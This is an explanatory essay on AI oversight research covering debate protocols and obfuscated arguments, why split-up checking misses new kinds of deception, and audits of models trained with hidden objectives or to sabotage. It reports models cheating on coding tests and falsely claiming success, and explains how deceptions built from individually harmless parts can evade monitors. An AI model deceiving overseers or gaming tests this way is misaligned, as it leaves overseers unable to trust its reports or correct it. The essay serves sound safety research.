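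Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. Bob could explain that checking a proof about prime numbers is much easier than factoring, so if his proof had a mistake, Alice should have found it. Their physics arguments had no such obvious clue. Mathematicians have also sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

They conclude that when the debaters have limited computing power, people can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, after Merlin and Arthur. Merlin writes a proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, possibly using coin flips, with a small chance of error. Many complexity theorists suspect MA is no larger than NP, in which case two debaters would give the judge little more than a single AI with a proof would. If the debaters have enough computing power to search the whole argument for mistakes, they could also write it all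 out and have a checker go through every step.

### How many checks are enough

How much random checking can achieve depends on how many flaws there are to find. If an argument has $N$ steps, $f$ of them are flawed, and a judge who makes no mistakes checks $m$ steps at random, the chance of finding a flaw is approximately

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{f}{N}\right)^m.$$

| Flawed steps out of 10,000 | Chance that 100 checks find at least one |
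|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99.4% |

Suppose a judge checks 100 steps of a 10,000-step argument and finds no flaws. This is strong evidence for the conclusion if at least 500 steps would have to be flawed for it to be false, but almost no evidence if a single flaw could make it false. To have a 99% chance of finding a single flaw, the judge would have to check 9,900 steps.

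The judge also has to be very sure about each step. If an argument depends on 30 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is $0.99^{30}$, or about 74%. At 96% per step, it is about 29%. This difference mattered in the physics debates. Barnes and Christiano published two honest arguments that each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree written out. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final claim was between probabilities of roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side, which is probably too much to ask.

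Each extra check also gives a true claim another chance to fail, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps and a single failed check is enough to reject the argument. With 100 checks, the judge would reject a flawless argument 63% of the time.

### Knowledge that doesn't fit the argument

According to Barnes and Christiano, the underlying problem is that an expert's reason for believing something can be structured very differently from any argument a layperson could follow. Experts have concepts that make their reasoning short, and they often trust those concepts from experience, not because they derived them from simpler principles. To persuade a layperson, they may have to do without the concepts and write a much longer argument, in which their expertise no longer helps them spot mistakes.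 Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could support with an argument laypeople can check.

The expert and the judge represent the question differently. If the expert can state their representation briefly, that may be enough to win. Suppose Alice claims that dominoes can cover the mutilated chessboard and supports this with thousands of claims about small regions. Bob can refute her without finding the false one, by asking the judge to count the squares of each colour. This reframing is short and works regardless of how Alice structured her argument.

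Bob can't give such a reply if his better representation is a feeling he developed by solving hundreds of problems. In the discussion of *Debate update*, one participant suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument looks obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step but may fail, because the expert's only reason for thinking the argument obfuscated may be that this approach to a problem tends to get messy.

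The same difficulty affects iterated amplification. A worker may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the resulting tree can look just like one that leads to the right answer until someone unpacks all of it. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions can't rest on arguments that are small or robust enough to check. Overseers would then have to find a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably locate, or find reasons to trust what a model has learned from data.

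### Letting the opponent be unsure

The most direct way to avoid obfuscated arguments is to have Alice write out the whole argument in steps a person could judge, and then have Bob point to a mistake. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an honest debater can then win with little more computation than solving the problem takes. But the version people can follow may be far longer than the AI's own reasoning. If its length were the square of the original, a million steps would become a trillion. Expanding only the steps Bob doubts would save most of this work, but he may then, once again, not know which steps to doubt.

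Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob a different job. He no longer has to find the flaw, only to express a reasonable degree of doubt about each subclaim. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They play as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into a small number of subclaims.
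3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction that Alice predicted, she gains points at his expense. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
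6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with one drawn at random according to Bob's estimate. The stakes increase by a fixed factor each round. With a factor of four, all previous rounds together are worth less than a third of the current one, so an honest Alice who finally catches Bob in an inconsistency more than makes up for her earlier losses.

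Alice's argument about RSA-2048 fails under these rules even though nobody can factor the number. Suppose she divides the range that contains the smaller prime into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob says that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his view that her conclusion is certainly wrong. Alice can pick any interval, but she can only guess which one contains the factor. If she picks an empty one, Bob's estimate is off by ten percentage points, and if she then splits that interval into ten, his next estimate will be off by only one. She can't reliably exploit his errors because she doesn't know where they are.

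Code review is a more practical example. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a long function but can see that it probably has one, and can ask for tests. If Alice's code has a fault that neither she nor Bob can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to her claims, and she can't reliably show that any particular probability is too low.

### Stable arguments

Bob could also use widespread doubt against an honest Alice, which is why the method needs a condition called stability. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of having the wrong answer. The split is $\rho$-stable if

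$$P(\text{wrong answer to the main claim}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for every $\varepsilon$, however the errors occur together.

A review might cover 60 studies, 40 of which find that a drug works. Its main claim, that most of the studies support the drug, is false only if at least ten of those 40 (a quarter) are wrong, so $\rho = 4$. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a 4% chance of being false. If a conclusion instead needs all 40 of its supporting claims to be true, a single error makes it false, so $\rho = 40$, and the same 1% chance of error in each claim could add up to a 40% chance that the conclusion is false.

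Stability therefore rules out arguments that a few hidden flaws could overturn. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is a natural requirement for fuzzy human judgements, since people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise claims being exactly right. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, because each step matters, but computers can check them. For other arguments, Alice may be able to improve stability by adding independent evidence.

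### What the theorems guarantee

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can correctly answer all its subquestions, she is guaranteed a minimum average payoff whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average payoff low, even when her argument is unstable and full of questions that neither of them can answer. The protocol is therefore conservative, because an unstable argument loses even if it is correct.

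Several qualifications limit what this means in practice:

- The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training will find it. The proof builds the strategy with a procedure that needs access to the correct answers, so nobody could run it on a hard problem.
- Bob's computing costs contain a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each split. This is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten, so "comparable effort" to Alice's requires narrow splits.
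- The guarantee is an average over many questions. It gives debaters a reason to be honest almost all the time, but the outcome of one debate doesn't prove that its answer is correct.
- The theorems treat human judgements as correct. If people are systematically wrong about the final claims, debaters learn to reproduce their mistakes.

The first version of the proof also defined stability incorrectly, using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The July 2026 revision corrects this by using the probability of each subclaim by itself.

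In the online discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving added the condition that Bob has to know roughly what Alice knows, which is plausible if both are copies of the same model. If Alice were much stronger, she might be able to make arguments Bob couldn't defend against.

### How far this should change minds

In the same discussion, Barnes said she was very impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title a bit misleading.

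Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, asked why. He thought the result should matter a great deal to most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, because it shows that such arguments need not help a dishonest debater win. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of recognising honest arguments. An overseer can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do so without also rejecting true conclusions supported only by long, fragile arguments. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in *Debate update*.

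Barnes is right about those examples, since an honest debater whose only argument is unstable still loses. But the protocol does more than ignore suspicious arguments, which would require the overseer to recognise them first. Its rewards discourage debaters from making such arguments even if the judge can't tell them apart from honest ones.

How much the remaining problem matters depends on how often true conclusions have stable arguments. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. She also hoped for a protocol that could identify cases where the debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians can when they check a proposed lemma. Such a protocol would let overseers trust some long, fragile arguments.

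### Choosing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

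Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Even if Bob knows nothing about the papers, he has a better than one in four chance of picking one of those. If she says that 50 papers support the assumption, her conclusion can be false even if she is wrong about only one, and his chance of picking it may be one in 50. A rule that limits $\rho$ to four would allow the claim about 66 papers and reject the one about 50.

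When Alice is wrong, the chance that one debate catches her is at least $\rho^{-d}$, where $d$ is the number of levels. With $\rho = 4$ and three levels, this is one in 64, so about 300 debates would catch her 99% of the time. Checking everything would require judging $99^3 = 970{,}299$ claims. The guarantee applies to each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Both are improvements on prover-estimator debate.

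Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if the only way to learn what people would judge is to ask them. If a conclusion depends on 10,000 separate steps all being correct, a checker who wants to be right 99% of the time must examine at least 9,800 of them. Debate can't avoid this without further information about where a mistake might be, which a better representation of the problem might provide.

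Debate may not be necessary for stable arguments. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops methods in which a single AI convinces the judge. According to Li and colleagues, these methods work if errors in a small fraction of the human judgements wouldn't change the answer (a requirement similar to stability), or if the judgements have a special algebraic structure.

### Tests in 2026

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models with one to eight billion parameters to play prover-estimator debate about long reading passages. Larger models judged the final claims. Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave most of them a probability near 50%.

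Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, but their experiment can't rule out weak models as the cause. They also list model size among their limitations and say their results don't refute the theory. The debates were short, and none deliberately tested hidden flaws, so the study is more informative about the difficulty of training the players than about obfuscated arguments.

Other experiments tested more ordinary forms of debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs, so that their existing knowledge wouldn't count as a benefit of debate. Judges who were initially less confident gained more from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training with debate made models less likely to exploit weaknesses in an AI judge. It leaves fuzzy tasks without automatic scoring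 to future work, although oversight would be most valuable there.

Irving thinks that most experiments since the physics debates have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wants future studies to use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and to test whether the judges reach the right answer very reliably, rather than whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

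Pfau suggested questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge wouldn't. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was also correct, so checking each step wouldn't show whether it was the textbook's. The debaters would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally use, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

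## Detecting a new kind of deception

A debate about a hidden flaw starts from a claim that one side believes is false, but an overseer searching an AI's work for deception may have no particular claim to dispute. If the deception is of a known kind, the overseer can write a list of questions. Did the program pass its tests only because the AI copied the expected answers into the code? Do the sources the AI cites exist? Does the AI agree with users who are plainly wrong? Different workers can answer these questions without seeing each other's material, so factored oversight suits known kinds of deception well.

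A deception is new here if nobody yet knows what question would expose it. Byrnes's watchers would miss it because each is waiting for a single kind of cue.

### Two harmless facts

Suppose an AI agent writes a file of distances in either miles or kilometres, and another program reads the file and assumes one unit or the other. Let $A$ be 1 if the agent writes miles and 0 if it writes kilometres, and let $B$ record in the same way what the program assumes. The results are wrong when the two differ:

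$$X = A \oplus B.$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1. If $A$ and $B$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

$$P(X=1 \mid A) = P(X=1 \mid B) = \tfrac12.$$

A worker who inspects only the file learns nothing about whether the results are wrong, and neither does a worker who inspects only the program. Someone who knows the units used in both can tell for certain. An agent that wanted to spoil the results could switch units, and both workers would report that everything looked normal.

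An overseer could have workers look at every pair of events in the record, but a deception may depend on more than two.

| Events that must be seen together | Groups among 100 events | Groups among 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 166 million |
| 5 | 75 million | 8.3 trillion |

One person spending a minute on each of the 75 million groups would need more than 600 working years. Models would be much faster, but if they wrongly flagged one harmless group in 10,000, the overseer would face about 7,500 false alarms.

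The number of groups is not the worst problem, though. Suppose the overseer has a set of past cases and knows in which of them the results were wrong. Suppose also that the cause is an exclusive-or of five events, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. In each case, a wrong group of five matches the outcome half the time by chance. After 34 cases, the expected number of wrong groups that have matched every time is

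$$\frac{75{,}287{,}520}{2^{34}} \approx 0.004.$$

The overseer could therefore almost certainly identify the right five events from 34 labelled cases. But for a new kind of deception, nobody has labelled cases or knows what form the combination takes, so the overseer needs a hypothesis about which events belong together.

A subquestion can sometimes narrow the search. A worker can ask "Which events involve the same file?" without knowing what the deception might be. If each of the 100 events shares a file with four others, only 200 pairs remain, and the mismatched units are among them. But suppose an agent tells one manager about a project's rising costs and another about its delays, so that neither realises the project is failing. These messages need not share a file, a date or a recipient. A worker would connect them only by asking what each manager now believes, which is also a general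 question but much harder to answer.

### True events in a false order

Text can also mislead by how it arranges facts. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A summary that puts the outing first makes it look as though she provoked the violence.

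Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark called MontageLie from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers then shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. They controlled the difficulty through the share of event pairs that the shuffle reversed. In a summary with ten events, which has 45 pairs, the easiest lies reversed 36 to 40 pairs and the hardest reversed 3 to 6.

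The table shows how often a checker scored a true summary higher than a misleading one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. All three methods used GPT-4o mini.

| Method | Easiest lies | Hardest lies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check each fact separately (FactScore) | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| Read the whole text | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Check each fact and the order of events (DoveScore) | 69% | 58% | 65% |

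Checking the facts separately was no better than chance. The stories weren't entirely true. A story that puts Amy's outing before the violence implies that the outing happened first, which is false. FactScore didn't detect this because splitting the story into facts discarded the order.

Adding one subquestion, about the order of events, made the divided method perform as well as reading the whole text. This is encouraging for decomposition, but the researchers knew which question to add because they had designed the lies. DoveScore also checks only the facts stated in a text, so it wouldn't penalise a summary that misled by leaving something out. GPT-4o mini wasn't very reliable when it read the whole text either, but it is a small model from 2024 and current models may do better.

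### When splitting claims helps

Fact-checkers normally know which claim they are checking, so they don't have to find a hypothesis first. Even so, splitting claims has produced mixed results. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites ProgramFC, a system that did better than checking claims whole. It turns a complex claim into subquestions, finds evidence for each and combines the verdicts. But in *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four facts barely changed GPT-4's accuracy, had mixed effects on smaller specialised checkers and multiplied the cost by two to four. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no consistent benefit across texts of different lengths and checkers of different strengths.

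How well decomposition works may depend heavily on whether each subclaim comes with the right evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting claims improved accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on one dataset when every subclaim had its own evidence. The benefit disappeared when every subclaim came with the same evidence for the whole claim. On another dataset, adding unreliable subclaims without their own evidence reduced accuracy by 5.2 points.

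Subquestions can also distract a model. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) reports that subquestions lowered accuracy on claims about numbers, mainly because some concerned side issues and the model's reasoning drifted towards those. Splitting a claim can even add errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the original claim supported only 86% of the subclaims that one method produced.

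Splitting a problem therefore works best when somebody already knows which parts matter and what evidence is relevant to each, and an overseer facing a new kind of deception lacks this knowledge.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the training worked. The model first learned from documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that the reward models used to score AI outputs share 52 biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why.

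An auditor could therefore observe dozens of odd habits that all arose because the model did whatever it believed reward models would score highly. A checklist of habits might catch the chocolate, but it doesn't include the motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the motive.

AI agents have since attempted the same task. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and examining the model's internal activity were key to success.

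In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave agents a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the tool to the response. The text described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases". The odd presence of chocolate gave the agent a lead, and the tool connected it to the motive. Without access to the training data, agents with the tool found the motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without the tool.

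The tool helped agents see what the odd habits had in common, but it didn't significantly increase the number they found. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

Agents did worse when they could search more of the training data. Agents limited to data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later data spent most of their effort there, because they assumed that misalignment starts in later training. That assumption is reasonable in general, but the invented study was in the first-stage data.

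*Diff Mining* (2026) describes another way to get leads without a checklist, by comparing a model's next-word predictions before and after fine-tuning. On Marks's model, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), which each pointed to one bias, and "AI", which pointed to the theme of the whole set. Somebody still has to recognise that "AI" is the theme rather than another item on the list.

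### Prepared scenarios and odd observations

Sheshadri and colleagues tested such audits more broadly, on 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, audits succeeded 35.5% of the time.

Some agents also received transcripts from 106 prepared scenarios, which is close to working from a checklist. Their success rate was lower, at 30.9%. The transcripts helped with some behaviours, such as deferring to users who were wrong (41 of 64 attempts succeeded, against 17 without transcripts), but made it harder to find models that withheld information from people who might harm animals (37 of 64, against 60). Agents that read the transcript summaries probed the model about a third as often as those without them, and half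 of these agents used their probes to test ideas from the scenarios, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself.

The most successful tools produced many varied prompts at once, and the best of them raised the success rate to 58%. One such tool had the model being tested write the user's side of a conversation. A model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic kept inventing users who said they worked there. Agents noticed this, investigated, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts, whereas agents limited to ordinary conversation rarely did.

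An odd observation doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model became much more excitable as a conversation went on, and the transcript summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy, a familiar category. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but finding the right one among many possibilities is hard.

People may be better at this, at least with some help. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work without hiding it. An automated agent ran about 2,100 test conversations based on 700 prepared instructions. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor read a selection of the conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

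The agent nearly always flagged the sabotage when it summarised a single conversation, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of summaries, many of which described milder misbehaviour. Averaging is especially likely to hide rare evidence. If ten conversations out of 2,000 get the maximum score of 10 and the rest get 0, the average is 0.05.

The auditor found many of the incriminating conversations by looking at ones with high scores for "bizarre behavior". This was a checklist item, but it was general enough to catch things nobody had predicted. "What is strange here?" may be the most useful subquestion for finding a new deception, provided that whoever follows up the answers can see enough to interpret them. The auditor also had the advantage of knowing that some of the models might be saboteurs.

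### Too few clear examples

Developers would like a detector that warns them whenever a model is being deceptive. To test it, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples are scarce. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They identify three difficulties.

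The behaviour may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play misleads its owner, but it may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. Developers can also train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, and it may do so without aiming to make Alice believe something false. To distinguish a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the other party believes.

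A model that appears to lie may be playing a part. In one widely used honesty test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility, who must tell the President whether classified documents are safe after a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were safe, and added stage directions about its rigid posture. The test counts this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone.

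A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. They think Gemini may have accepted the new identity, in which case its answers were honest mistakes.

They consider five ways around these problems, including looking for statements the model knows to be false, relying on its written reasoning, and deliberately training models to deceive. They think all five are worth pursuing but may not be enough even together. Looking for known falsehoods, for example, still requires researchers to establish what the model believes.

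New kinds of deception make evaluation harder still. Researchers could train a detector on nine known kinds and test whether it generalises to a tenth. But somebody would already have thought of the tenth, so success would be only indirect evidence that the detector could catch kinds nobody has thought of. The auditing exercises have a similar weakness, because researchers planted every behaviour the auditors were looking for. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop on their own.

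### Old tricks in new combinations

A defender of factored oversight can reply that few deceptions are entirely new. Most of them probably recombine familiar elements, such as a false date, a missing fact or a flattering remark. An overseer could cover all 190 pairs of 20 known tricks with just 20 questions, one for each trick, as long as each trick remains visible when it is combined with another. The reordered stories are consistent with this, since a single question about order exposed many of them regardless of plot.

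The reply is weaker for deceptions like the one with miles and kilometres, in which neither part is deceptive on its own. Overseers can add a question about units once they have seen such a case, and over time a good list of such questions will cover more of the cases that arise. Learning from the first case is enough when the stakes are low, but not when a single successful deception could do irreversible harm.

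### Reading the model instead of its record

The defender's other reply is that the model may contain the story in one place, so the overseer might not have to work it out from scattered events. An agent that deliberately writes distances in miles for a program that expects kilometres probably represents the mismatch internally as it writes the file. An overseer who could read that representation would not need to search millions of groups of events.

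One tool for this is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports that these oracles match or beat other ways of reading a model's internals on auditing tests. But someone has to ask the oracle a question, and it answers better when given a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for a new kind of deception doesn't have. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on models that each hid a secret word. The oracles named the word correctly in 17% to 65% of attempts when they answered freely. All four did better when they could score a list of 20 candidates, and accuracy more than doubled in the best case.

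Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their agents a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which does not need to be given a question. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, whatever they are about.

The tool has already helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that, well before it answered, the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it is hard to imagine what question would have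 led them to the same observation.

This is good evidence that an overseer can sometimes get a hypothesis without guessing it first. It helps less with behaviour that is a learned reflex, because the model may have no plan to describe. And if several models each contribute a harmless part, perhaps none of them represents the whole.

The descriptions also contain false details, so the researchers rely on recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Each description is about 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so covering a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Overseers must therefore choose which passages to examine, and they must also choose where in the model to look. For Marks's model, descriptions of activations from just before the midpoint of the network mentioned reward-model bias. Descriptions from two-thirds of the way through often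 mentioned individual biases, but not the idea connecting them.

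## Judging whether research is asking the right question

Reading a model's internal activity may expose a plan to deceive, but an honest model can also mislead its overseers if its research rests on a mistaken idea. When the overseers share that idea, every step can pass inspection because they use it to judge them.

### The aether

By the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists were confident that light is a wave. Sound travels through air and ripples travel through water, so physicists assumed that light must travel through something too, which they called the aether. That assumption gave them precise questions, such as whether moving water drags the aether along and how fast the Earth moves through the aether.

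In 1818, Augustin-Jean Fresnel proposed that transparent materials drag the aether partially. Light moves through still water at $c/n$, where $c$ is its speed in empty space and $n$ is about 4/3. According to Fresnel, if the water flows at speed $v$ in the same direction, the light's speed becomes

$$\frac{c}{n} + v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right),$$

so the light gains about 7/16 of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau measured the effect in 1851 and found good agreement. A reviewer could have checked his apparatus, his arithmetic and his comparison with the formula without finding a serious fault.

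The formula is right, but there is no aether. In Einstein's special relativity, published in 1905, speeds don't simply add. Combining $c/n$ with $v$ gives

$$\frac{c/n + v}{1 + v/(nc)} \approx \frac{c}{n} + v\left(1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

when $v$ is much smaller than $c$. Fizeau had measured something real while trying to find out how water drags a substance that doesn't exist.

In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the aether by sending light back and forth along two perpendicular arms. If the Earth moves at speed $v$ along one arm, light should take longer on that arm than on the other by about $Lv^2/c^3$, where $L$ is the length of each arm. With arms effectively 11 metres long and the Earth orbiting at 30 kilometres per second, turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern of light by about 0.4 of a wavelength. They observed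 less than a twentieth of that shift.

Even this didn't force physicists to give up the aether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that moving objects shrink slightly in the direction of travel, which would hide the difference. In its final form, Lorentz's theory predicted the same measurements as Einstein's, but Einstein's didn't need an aether.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, use the aether as an example of unreliable scientific judgement. They say physicists accepted it despite a lack of supporting evidence. This is a little unfair, because the other waves physicists knew well all had a medium, and Fizeau's result looked like direct support. The example is therefore more worrying for anyone who checks research piece by piece, since correct results strengthened a mistaken belief.

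Physicists assumed an aether when they framed the problem, and splitting the problem into subquestions would have kept that assumption. A worker in an HCH tree who had to find the Earth's speed through the aether could ask other workers for the length of the interferometer's arms, the wavelength of the light and the size of the fringe shift. Those workers could answer every question correctly and never learn that the original question was a bad one.

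### When experiments can help

Experiments and mathematics eventually led physicists to abandon the wrong framing. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what he calls normal science, researchers must also interpret results, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments or formal proofs. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, they can evaluate work only by thinking and arguing about it.

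Relativity was a great conceptual breakthrough, but it was not conceptual research by this definition, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have evaluated normal science well and conceptual research fairly poorly. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, but the conceptual part includes descriptions of how AI could become dangerous, overall strategies, and some of the reasoning behind a claim that a system is safe.

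Even normal science depends on noticing bad assumptions. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers, so a researcher who trusted only measurements might conclude that biology is messy and that the answer depends on the method. The commenter's explanation was that one experiment measured something other than what was intended. It may have timed how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between two cells, which can happen well before the cells have reabsorbed it.

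Carlsmith replied that an experiment could probably test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. That is a fair defence of checking, but somebody has to suspect the assumption first.

### Safety research without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply these worries to a popular plan for making advanced AI safe. Under the plan, AI agents help people study the next, more capable generation of agents. This research ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents aren't scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

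Their argument assumes that nobody is sabotaging the research. Even without scheming agents, the plan can produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

The difficulty lies in what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task lacks the clear success criteria of a crisp task such as proving a theorem, but people may still judge it well, as when they decide whether a picture contains a bus. It is hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Extra reviewers then don't help much, because they tend to make the same mistake.

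One such task is deciding what an experiment shows about safety. Developers can't test a dangerous AI by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe, so they study substitutes, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of weaker models. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer about the AI itself from those results. Choosing which lines of research deserve more effort requires similar judgement.

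Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes by AI agents to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested what the test is about. If agents invent their own measures of safety, a flaw in one measure can affect every later study that tries to improve scores on it.

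Current models already give some grounds for concern. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default when Anthropic gave it impossible coding tasks. In a similar test by OpenAI, GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such failures today by checking a definite outcome, but there is no such outcome to check when judging whether an experiment is relevant.

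Other sciences can find their mistakes later without serious harm, as physicists did after believing in the aether for decades. But if a safety assessment is too optimistic, developers may discover the mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous system.

### Ten studies and one assumption

Splitting a safety assessment into studies still leaves the question of how to combine their results. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new agent isn't scheming. All ten may depend on the same theory of how agents behave, such as the "persona selection model", roughly the idea that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to portray. If the theory is wrong, the evidence from all ten papers may be unreliable.

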